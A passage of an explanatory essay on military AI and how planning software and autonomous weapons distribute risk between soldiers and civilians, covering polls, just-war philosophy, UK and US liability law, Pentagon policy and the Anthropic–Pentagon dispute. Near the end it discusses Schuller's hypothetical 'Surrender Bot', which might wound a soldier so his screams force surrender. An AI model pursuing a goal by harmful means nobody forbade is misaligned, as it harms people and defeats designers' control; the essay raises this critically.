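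Younger people may be less demanding. Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities, and reported the results in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets seem more cautious. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned the other way. The two groups of cadets may really differ, but their answers may also differ because the ROTC cadets were rating imaginary systems, while the West Point cadets had just spent ten rounds getting unreliable advice.

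*Trust but verify* cites a study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of personnel who work beside troops under fire and direct their air support. These personnel preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard to drones when ground troops were in combat. Drone operators disputed the findings, and a preference doesn't show which aircraft leads to fewer casualties. But the study suggests that soldiers don't automatically welcome a machine because someone tells them it will protect them.

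### What the public wants

According to Lushenko's summary, an early experiment by Michael Horowitz, published in 2016, found that public support for fully autonomous weapons rose when they protected soldiers and when other countries were developing them. The result predates the use of AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, so it's better evidence that these reasons affect support than of how many people support such weapons now.

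The British firm Public First polled 10,300 people online for Politico. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian newspaper's summary of the poll, 33 percent of Germans would let AI make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield even if it were less transparent, compared with 26 percent of people in each of France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The share who wanted humans to make these decisions ranged from 47 percent in Germany to 57 percent in the United Kingdom. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) charted views on human and AI control of weapons in the same five countries in June 2026, probably using figures from this poll. Politis' *Politico Poll* dates a Public First survey in those countries to February 2026, and this is probably the same poll.

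Americans' answers about human control of AI weapons depend heavily on the wording of the question. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 2,200 US adults for an advocacy group in March, found that 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", while 11 percent disagreed. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to take a life without a human making the final decision, 29 percent said yes and 57 percent said no.

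Competition with other countries also affects public support for AI weapons. In 2025, Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives the sample as 3,128 adults. Among the officers in Lushenko's survey, however, trust in a system did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted it. But trust differs from support, and a person who distrusts AI weapons could still want them if an enemy had them.

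These polls didn't ask people to choose between human control and their own soldiers' lives, the choice for which Horowitz's older result would matter most. Many respondents may not have thought about that choice before. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports a September poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran. Their answers could change quickly if they learned that human approval had led to soldiers' deaths, or that a machine had killed soldiers by mistake.

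## What a state owes its own soldiers

Polls can measure how much danger to soldiers the public would accept, but not how much a government is entitled to impose on them. Philosophers argued about this at length after drones let pilots attack from another continent. Their arguments also apply to planning software, which affects how much danger soldiers face even when no robot takes their place.

### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

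In a 2010 paper called *Moral Predators*, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted drones. His argument rests on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the principle in full. In outline, the argument is:

1. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
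2. For some justified missions, a drone does the job as well as a crewed aircraft, with no crew aboard to lose.
3. Therefore, commanders must use drones for those missions.

The principle also forbids means that violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, so a commander may not use just any method to protect his pilots.

According to *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014), Strawser saw drones as the latest step in a long effort to move fighters further from their enemies. His 2010 argument covered only weapons with a human in or on the loop. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses the same principle to defend autonomous weapons, arguing that such machines get their goals from people. But an autonomous weapon satisfies the second premise only if it identifies targets well enough. Otherwise it may protect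 a pilot but kill other friendly troops by mistake.

For planning software, the principle rules out any plan if another would achieve at least as much with fewer deaths. It helps much less in choosing among the plans that remain. Read literally, its first premise allows any lethal risk that helps at all. Olsthoorn describes manned torpedoes that the Japanese navy used in the Second World War, whose pilots had no chance of survival and made the weapon only slightly more accurate. The first premise would have permitted these torpedoes if the side using them had a just cause and nothing safer gave the same accuracy. Strawser could object that ordering a pilot to do this makes the world worse, but to apply that test, somebody has to set an exchange rate between the pilot's life and the gain in accuracy.

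### Does safety make war easier to start?

Many critics of drones accept that protecting soldiers is good but worry that leaders will use force more readily once they can attack without losing anyone. David Cortright, in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), doesn't object to keeping forces safer but fears that cheap, low-risk weapons weaken the moral and political limits on using force. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that commanders think carefully before sending pilots into danger and presumably hesitate less over sending a drone. It quotes a 2014 report by the Stimson Center, a US think tank, which warned of "a slippery slope leading to continual or wider wars".

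Olsthoorn gives this worry some support. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, so its operators may be better able to avoid killing civilians. But the United States has also used drones for targeted killings in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where it was not at war and crewed aircraft were not an option. If the alternative was no attack, using drones increased civilian deaths.

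Strawser replies, according to *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post, that drones are not special in this respect, because any technological advantage improves a country's chance of success and so makes war more tempting. This is true, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmless. A better reply, published in Lawfare, is that refusing safer technology to keep pressure on political leaders is "illegitimate hostage-taking." On this view, a state that leaves soldiers in danger to restrain its politicians is using those soldiers' lives as a tool.

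That seems right about any particular mission, but soldiers also have an interest in how many missions there are. If machines cut deaths per operation by 80 percent and the government then launches six times as many operations, total deaths rise by 20 percent. Strawser's principle can't prevent this, because it governs the means a commander uses after someone has decided to fight. A country could make it harder to start a war, for example by requiring a vote in parliament, without making its soldiers less safe once they are in one.

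Another objection is that killing without risk is unfair. In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf asks whether soldiers' permission to kill each other depends on both sides being at risk. Strawser answers that a soldier fighting for a just cause does not owe an unjust enemy a chance to kill him. This answer works only for the side whose cause is just, and both sides usually believe theirs is.

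Strawser concedes that if studies proved that drones make it harder to win over local people, he would not want armed forces to use them. Olsthoorn reports that a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. The commander had reason to exaggerate. But if drone strikes do help the enemy recruit, an attack that puts no pilot at risk could still lead to the deaths of soldiers on the ground.

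### Soldiers against civilians

Removing risk from soldiers can also move it onto civilians. In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that armies should sometimes accept this. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, sets out their position, which has roughly this form:

1. A state has a special duty to protect its own citizens and people in territory it effectively controls.
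2. A soldier is a citizen in uniform and, in Israel, often a conscript.
3. The state has no such duty to other civilians.
4. Therefore, an army fighting among civilians outside its control should rank its own soldiers' safety above theirs.

Kasher and Yadlin still rank the state's own civilians above its soldiers. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that soldiers must sometimes take risks beyond those the mission requires to spare foreign civilians too. Walzer (2016) says that Kasher and Yadlin would require "zero" such risk, at least of Israeli soldiers fighting in Gaza under the conditions the two describe.

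Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 with four imaginary cases. In each, Hezbollah has captured an Israeli village and the army has to retake it. The civilians in the village are Israelis in the first case, Americans who came to support Israel in the second, and Americans who came to protest against its policies in the third. In the last, the Israelis have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the civilians' nationality and political opinions don't change how much danger the soldiers should accept, so the soldiers owe the Lebanese the same care as the Israelis.

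Kasher and Yadlin objected that an Israeli village is under Israel's effective control, so Israel owes the higher duty to everyone inside. Margalit and Walzer answered that if Israel controlled the village, its army would not have to fight its way in. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer had the better argument on this point, and that seems right.

In a letter printed the same year, Kasher and Yadlin said that the Hebrew version of Margalit and Walzer's article required soldiers to take more risk than noncombatants, which would rule out helicopters and tanks. Margalit and Walzer narrowed their claim in another exchange, with Sternhell. They did not say that the United States should care for Afghans as much as for Americans in general. For instance, it owes health care to its own citizens but not to Afghans.

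McMahan says in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that giving soldiers priority over civilians is plausible at most for those fighting a just war. Software can't check this condition, and whoever sets its weights will nearly always believe that their own side's war is just.

### How much risk must soldiers accept?

Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, sort the debate into three camps: Kasher and Yadlin put soldiers first, Margalit and Walzer put civilians first, and Luban values all lives equally. Luban's position is the easiest to turn into a calculation. He compares close and distant fighting using what he calls the risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk that distant fighting imposes on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. If the ratio is above one, distant fighting adds more risk for civilians than it removes for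 soldiers.

He illustrates this with Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians inside. Luban supposes that a warning would save any civilians, who would otherwise all be killed or hurt, but would give Richards a 50 percent chance of injury or death if Germans were there. That gives a ratio of two to one. But if only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards's risk falls to 5 percent and the ratio rises to 20 to one. (Luban leaves the civilian risk at 100 percent. Averaging it over all the cellars too would give 18 to one, which doesn't affect his argument.)

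The size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. Luban thinks a 50 percent chance of death or injury may be too much to ask of a soldier, while 5 percent may not be. His simplest rule is that soldiers may not choose tactics with a ratio above one. He then argues that military honor requires more of them, because their own violence creates the danger to civilians. He compares them to a person who blasts rock for a living, who must not run away and leave bystanders to face an explosion. For the same reason, he rejects Kasher and Yadlin's distinction between nationalities. A soldier may have a special duty to protect his own people from the enemy, but everyone has a duty not to kill innocent people carelessly.

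Luban also asked several US Army officers who taught ethics at West Point. One major wrote that he was not sure a soldier must treat his life as worth less than a civilian's, but insisted that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban admits that a handful of officers with philosophical training are not a representative sample.

The Kosovo war of 1999 shows how uneven the exchange can be. NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and no NATO personnel died in combat. Olsthoorn puts civilian deaths at about 500, and Luban puts them at more than a thousand. These totals don't give a risk transfer ratio, though, because nobody knows how many civilians low-altitude bombing would have spared or how many aircrew would have died.

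### A system told only to protect its own side

Suppose a force has to clear fighters from a crowded district. Searching house to house would kill an expected six soldiers and 10 civilians, while shelling the buildings would kill an expected one soldier and 60 civilians. Software programmed only to minimize its own side's losses would recommend shelling, however many civilians it would kill. This repeats Paxson's error, except that the group left out is now civilians.

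Shelling saves five soldiers but kills 50 more civilians than the house search would, or ten for each soldier saved. Luban would therefore reject it, as would a commander who valued each of his own soldiers five times as much as a civilian. The software would choose the house search if it counted each civilian death as more than a tenth of a soldier's. Kasher and Yadlin use a ranking instead of a weight. As Walzer reads it, their ranking would not require the army to accept the five extra soldiers' deaths, however many civilians the shelling killed, though legal limits on civilian harm would still apply.

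Luban also warns against pretending that close and distant fighting are the only choices, since an army can often go around a building, wait or withdraw. If nobody enters those options into the software, it will make shelling look more necessary than it is. He doubts that anyone can usually calculate the ratio, though an army may know how many of its soldiers were hurt per hundred houses searched.

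Luban's argument about "assets" creates a difficulty for designers. He rejects the claim that a soldier's life should count for more than a civilian's because the soldier is also useful to the mission, and calls this double counting. The army may sacrifice a soldier as an asset, but as a human being he is worth the same as anyone else. If the soldier gets credit for lives he may save later, the civilian should too, since she might be a surgeon.

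In the hill example, a formula that valued soldiers only for their usefulness in later battles stopped protecting them in the last one, so the designer had to add a separate weight for their lives. Using both weights is harmless when every plan puts only soldiers at risk. But if the same formula weighs soldiers against civilians, it counts each soldier twice, for their life and for their usefulness, and each civilian at most once. This is likely in a combat simulation, which models what soldiers do in later battles but not the future work of civilians, such as a surgeon treating patients. Designers can avoid this double counting by leaving out future usefulness whenever a plan shifts danger between soldiers and civilians.

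### When a machine directs soldiers

All these arguments assume that a human commander decides who takes the risk. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think this may change. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had compared future teams of people and machines to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more minotaurs, which have a human body and the head of a beast. In their version AI is the head, and it supervises or commands the humans. The argument goes roughly as follows:

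1. AI is better at the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones.
2. Teams that give each task to whoever does it best are likely to beat teams that don't.
3. Therefore, winning teams are likely to have machines making decisions and people carrying them out.

Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future* summarizes the first premise in much the same terms. Ukraine's ground robots are some evidence against that premise, since they already do dangerous physical work while people make most of the decisions. The evidence for AI's tactical judgement is also mixed, given COA-GPT's losses. But the forecast could come true without an army appointing a machine as commander. If software issues a new plan every minute and an officer approves each one without time to study it, the soldiers are already following the software's plans rather than the officer's.

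Whether soldiers have agreed to this depends on what they accepted when they joined. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) expresses the traditional view that taking risks is an essential part of being a soldier. From that, one might argue:

1. By enlisting, a soldier agrees to obey lawful orders that could kill him.
2. An order based on a machine's plan is still a lawful order.
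3. Therefore, the soldier has consented to the risk.

The argument that soldiers consent to danger doesn't cover conscripts, who never agreed to serve. It also treats consent to some danger as consent to any danger. The US Army tells its soldiers to accept no unnecessary risk, and a recruit could reasonably take that as part of the agreement. The duty Strawser describes falls on the person giving the order, and a soldier's willingness to obey doesn't remove it.

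Soldiers' consent therefore seems to cover a machine's plan when an accountable commander has seen the expected losses and judged them worth accepting. It then matters little who drafted the plan. Their consent doesn't plausibly cover losses that nobody weighed. In a fast battle, soldiers would rely on the exchange rate or limit on losses that the commander had set beforehand.

Strawser's principle could even favor the minotaur. If an AI commander achieved the same results as a human one and lost fewer soldiers, insisting on the human would expose troops to unnecessary risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. The same test should apply to an AI commander, because it could halve total deaths and still wrong one platoon by sending it forward every time.

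### What the law of armed conflict protects

The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A commander who wastes his own soldiers' lives attacking a lawful target may break his country's military law, but he generally doesn't break the law of armed conflict. The wounded are an exception, because the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them whichever side they belong to and allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. Software that sent help first to the wounded soldiers most likely to fight again would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

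The laws of war cover able-bodied soldiers mostly through limits on harming civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage" that planners anticipate. Planners must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Luban explains that the treaty doesn't define "feasible". Some delegations at the negotiations wanted the term to take account of the success of military operations. In its commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls this too broad, because an army could use it to justify neglecting its humanitarian obligations.

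States and lawyers disagree about whether keeping one's own troops safe counts as a military advantage. Australia declared when it joined the treaty that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. On a narrower reading, the advantage must come from what the attack does to the enemy, and the attackers' safety matters only in deciding which precautions are feasible. Suppose a force shells a house to kill a sniper, avoiding an assault in which five of its soldiers would have died. Australia's reading counts both the five lives saved and the sniper's death towards justifying harm to the family next door, while the narrower reading counts only the sniper's death.

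Luban accepts that force protection counts, but with a limit. If one tactic's only advantage over another is that it saves more soldiers, he thinks the additional civilians it kills may not outnumber the soldiers it saves. He infers this from the word "excessive", and the treaty gives no number. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, is more permissive. It makes such an attack a war crime only if the civilian harm is "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage, and Luban complains that this dramatically weakens the standard.

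He also rejects the popular argument that soldiers' lives should get extra weight because voters may turn against a war if casualties rise. The treaty requires the advantage to be military. If public anxiety counted, an army from a more fearful country would be free to kill more civilians. For the same reason, a government couldn't lawfully raise the weight on its soldiers' lives before an election and use the new figure to justify more civilian deaths.

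### Smith v Ministry of Defence

Soldiers who want to hold their own government responsible must therefore rely mainly on national law and human rights law. The leading British case began with another friendly fire incident in Iraq. On 25 March 2003, two days after the Patriot shot down the Tornado, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another near Basra, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and wounding two others. Allbutt's widow and the two wounded men sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence, arguing that it should have fitted the tanks with devices to tell friend from foe and equipment showing crews where they were and which way they were looking. They also said it should have trained crews better to recognize vehicles.

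Other families sued over soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armored Snatch Land Rovers. Some relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life.

The Ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial, relying partly on combat immunity, a doctrine that prevents people from suing over negligence during fighting. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused. All seven judges agreed that the Convention still protected British soldiers serving in Iraq. A majority also held that combat immunity is narrow and doesn't automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made before the fighting. Lord Hope, who wrote for the majority, thought the right to life would seldom apply to high-level political choices or the actions of troops in contact with the enemy, but might apply to some decisions in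 between. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared the ruling would lead to court cases over the conduct of war.

The ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that the Ministry had been negligent. In 2017 the government apologized to the family of Private Phillip Hewett, who died in a Snatch Land Rover, and settled their claim. The settlement left open how much protection the right to life requires.

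Parliament has since made late claims harder. Under the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021, a court can no longer extend the normal three-year limit for injury and death claims from overseas operations beyond six years. The time generally runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, what caused the harm. This matters for planning software because a family might not learn for years that a program had ranked the fatal plan first. For warlike operations abroad, a minister can also revive a rule that stopped service personnel from suing the Crown until Parliament suspended it in 1987.

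### The Feres doctrine in the United States

US law still has a similar rule. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't cover injuries to service members that arise out of their service. The ruling covered the cases of a soldier who died in a barracks fire and two who were treated by army surgeons, one of whom left a towel inside his patient. Since 2019, Congress has allowed claims for malpractice at military medical facilities, but the Pentagon decides them and claimants can't take them to court.

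Judges have criticized Feres for decades. Justice Scalia wrote in a 1987 dissent that the Court had decided it wrongly. But overturning it would do little for a soldier harmed by a bad plan in a war abroad, because the Act separately excludes claims arising from combat in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country.

A soldier could try suing the company that made the software. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court protected manufacturers of military equipment from such suits under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the manufacturer must have warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The company would probably have a defence if the Army specified a formula that left out deaths, but a weaker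 one if its own programmers chose how much weight to give deaths and never told the Army.

Even then, the claim could fail because the harm happened in combat. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of passengers sued the government and the companies that made the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992.

### What a soldier could claim

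No court appears to have decided a claim over an AI-made battle plan. The table applies the existing rules to several ways such a plan could go wrong.

| What went wrong | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A commander accepted a wasteful plan during the fighting | Combat immunity probably blocks a negligence claim | Feres blocks a claim against the government |
| The military bought software that ignored deaths, or trained staff badly to use it | A negligence or right-to-life claim might reach trial | Feres blocks a claim against the government |
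| The software's maker chose a bad weight and hid it | A claim against the company is possible | A claim against the company is possible, but may fail because of its defences |
| Nobody was at fault | The Armed Forces Compensation Scheme can pay for injury or death caused by service | Military and veterans' benefits can pay for injury or death in service |

Some decisions could fit either of the first two rows. Setting an exchange rate looks like a decision about equipment when the Ministry does it while buying the software, but like part of the battle when staff change the rate an hour before an attack. A British judge might therefore hear a claim about a bad default setting but reject one about the same number entered by an officer.

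The claimant would also have to prove that the fault caused the harm. In the river crossing, the family of one of the nine soldiers would need to show that the commander would have chosen the slow plan if the software had counted deaths. He might have picked the fast one anyway because enemy reserves were coming. To settle this, the court would need a record of the plans he saw, the casualty estimates shown with them and the reasons for his choice. If the software saved only the plan he approved, the family would probably lose.

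## Must a human decide? The rules and the arguments

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, points out that the 2023 edition again failed to clarify this phrase. A commander might exercise that judgment by approving each target, or by deciding when and where to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

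### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Officials must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

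The directive requires "rigorous" testing of weapons that use AI, but it sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of attacks on friendly forces. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, which is only partly right.

The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition covers friendly troops, though it doesn't mention them. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado jet fired deliberately but intended to destroy a missile. The directive calls for developers to reduce this risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so, like the Army's rules on risk,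 it doesn't set a goal of zero deaths.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these approvals, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption can get protection to troops sooner. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules.

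The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. ETO, which tracks AI legislation, summarizes a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including why it was granted and how long it is expected to last.

### Approving an attack and approving a risk

A commander can keep a human in the loop for every attack without deciding how much danger his own troops should face. In the river crossing, he could approve every artillery strike in the fast plan without seeing the estimate that nine of the brigade's soldiers would die. Another commander could compare both plans, choose the slow one with its three expected deaths, and let autonomous weapons select targets during the crossing. He would have decided how much danger his soldiers should face, even without a human in the loop for every attack.

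Directive 3000.09 deals with attacks. It excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't appear to cover supply robots or planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would bring more targeting software under the directive, but a program that only chose which company of troops crossed which bridge would probably remain outside it.

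The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is broader. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also orders a policy on governing AI within 90 days and standard test methods within 120, and both could cover planning software. But it sets no standard for the casualties that a plan may cause. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure". If the Army asked for software that ranked plans by speed, the software would meet this definition as long as it always put the fastest plan first, even if that plan would get many soldiers killed.

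US Army officers must refer a risk up the chain of command when it exceeds what their superior will tolerate. This is the clearest rule requiring a human decision about danger to troops, and it applies whether or not a staff uses AI. But it works only if the officer knows how great the danger is, and planning software may not display that.

| Rule | Decisions about what to attack | Decisions about danger to one's own troops |
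|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must allow "appropriate" human judgment | Covers friendly fire by weapons, but apparently not planning software |
| 2026 White House memorandum | AI must be reliable and controllable | AI must be reliable and controllable, with no standard for casualties |
| US Army risk manual | Commanders weigh the risks of an operation | A commander with enough authority must accept the risk |
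| Law of armed conflict | Attackers must limit harm to civilians | Mostly leaves the matter to each state |

### Pressure to loosen the rules

The White House memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new edition, though it may have issued one without publicity. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, about the risks that a rapid update could pose to US servicemembers and allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

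The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice. The chapter suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

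When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Sending a brigade across a river is surely such a decision, so the assurance might cover danger to troops as well as attacks. But the official was answering a reporter, not issuing a rule, and didn't define "critical".

Semafor reported in June 2026 that British officials were considering a similar change, lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". An enemy's decision to remove humans matters to British soldiers if it makes the enemy's weapons faster or harder to jam, but it doesn't make British sensors any better at recognizing British troops.

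Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under the United Nations convention that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, but they have not agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. A treaty limited to weapons would probably not cover planning software.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, over who decides how the military may use them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon order called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the association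 calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

Both positions can be defended as protecting troops. The White House memorandum, which doesn't name Anthropic, makes the government's case. "To protect American warfighters", it requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers could die if, for example, a supplier switched off a base's air defence software during an attack.

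The case for letting a company set limits is that an unreliable model can also kill the soldiers it is supposed to help. If it can't tell friendly troops from enemy ones well enough, using it in an autonomous weapon may be lawful and still endanger the side using it. The supplier may also know of weaknesses that the military hasn't found.

A contract could address both dangers by ruling out a use in advance and denying the company any means of switching the system off. If the military knows about a limit before a war, it has time to find another supplier, which it wouldn't have if the company shut the system down in the middle of a battle. Such a contract would not satisfy a government that wants every lawful use of the best available model, and a company might object that it couldn't enforce a limit once the military had the software.

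The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, so a company subject to the order might keep supplying the military for a while.

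### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions in its annual defence bill. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing. Only the Senate's version includes this provision. The Pentagon is already working towards a similar command, and Hegseth wants a pathway to it by October 2027.

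The bill was evidently still open in late October 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on legislators to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

Who controls testing may matter more to soldiers than the new command's name or budget. A command that wants to field robots quickly has a reason to pass them in its own tests, but its own people would operate many of them and could be the first to suffer if they failed. On 1 October the Army ordered faster work on autonomous systems that it wants in service by fiscal 2028, including ones that breach obstacles and ones that fire on targets. A breaching robot could replace engineers in one of the most dangerous jobs in an assault, but a system that fires on targets could mistake those engineers for the enemy.

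### A friendly-fire order in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for leaving lethal decisions to people, based partly on a decision he got wrong. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. The platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge.

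Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking Ramos's patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

Ramos thinks that AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he wants it to inform the decision and not to make it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

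1. Ground combat is chaotic, and the enemy deliberately hides and deceives.
2. A figure in a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, so soldiers have to infer people's intentions from the context.
3. AI compares sensor data with patterns it has learned, but doesn't understand what it detects.
4. Therefore, people should make the lethal decisions in ground combat.

He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

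His own experience gives this argument little support. He had the context, and it misled him because all the reports agreed. A machine also doesn't need to understand a scene to make fewer mistakes than an exhausted platoon leader. To decide which is safer, we would need error rates for both in the same conditions, and one bad order can't provide them. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that airspace is harder for automation than he implies.

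The first premise is stronger. A system trained mostly on clear views of soldiers may fail when they are covered in dust or half hidden behind a wall, and may do so with high confidence. A person who is unsure can ask the next platoon where its people are. This helps only if the person has doubts, and Ramos apparently had none, so his suggestion of a machine that flags contradictions may be the most useful part of his case.

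His other reason for keeping a human decision is that a machine can't take responsibility the way he did. Immediately afterward, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An officer who expects to answer for casualties has a reason to be careful, and the wounded can learn who gave the order and why.

But a commander can also reasonably answer for what a weapon does within limits he set in advance, such as the area, the permitted targets and the level of certainty it needs before firing. Requiring a person to approve each shot can even put the blame in the wrong place. The reprimand an Army board recommended after the Patriot shot down the Navy jet may be an example. In such cases, the requirement may protect the people who designed the system and the training more than it protects the troops.

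### Goals that fit into numbers

In 2019, Schuller, in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, took a more selective approach than Ramos. Schuller, a Marine lieutenant colonel at the US Naval War College, asked which legal duties a machine could carry out. In outline:

1. For the foreseeable future, an AI system will need goals that people can express as numbers.
2. Some legal duties fit this requirement. Whether an underwater contact is an enemy submarine is a question of fact, and a system can hold fire until its certainty passes a cutoff that people have chosen.
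3. Other duties fit it badly. The ban on causing unnecessary suffering depends on a judgment about which people themselves disagree.
4. Therefore, whether an AI weapon can obey the law depends partly on the task it has.

Schuller illustrates the third step with an imaginary robot called Surrender Bot, which carries a laser and learns how to make enemy soldiers give up. It might learn to destroy the weapons in their hands, or to wound one man so that his screams persuade the others. He thinks the designers must assume that the robot may use any tactic they haven't explicitly forbidden. But if they forbid almost everything, the robot becomes predictable and loses much of its advantage.

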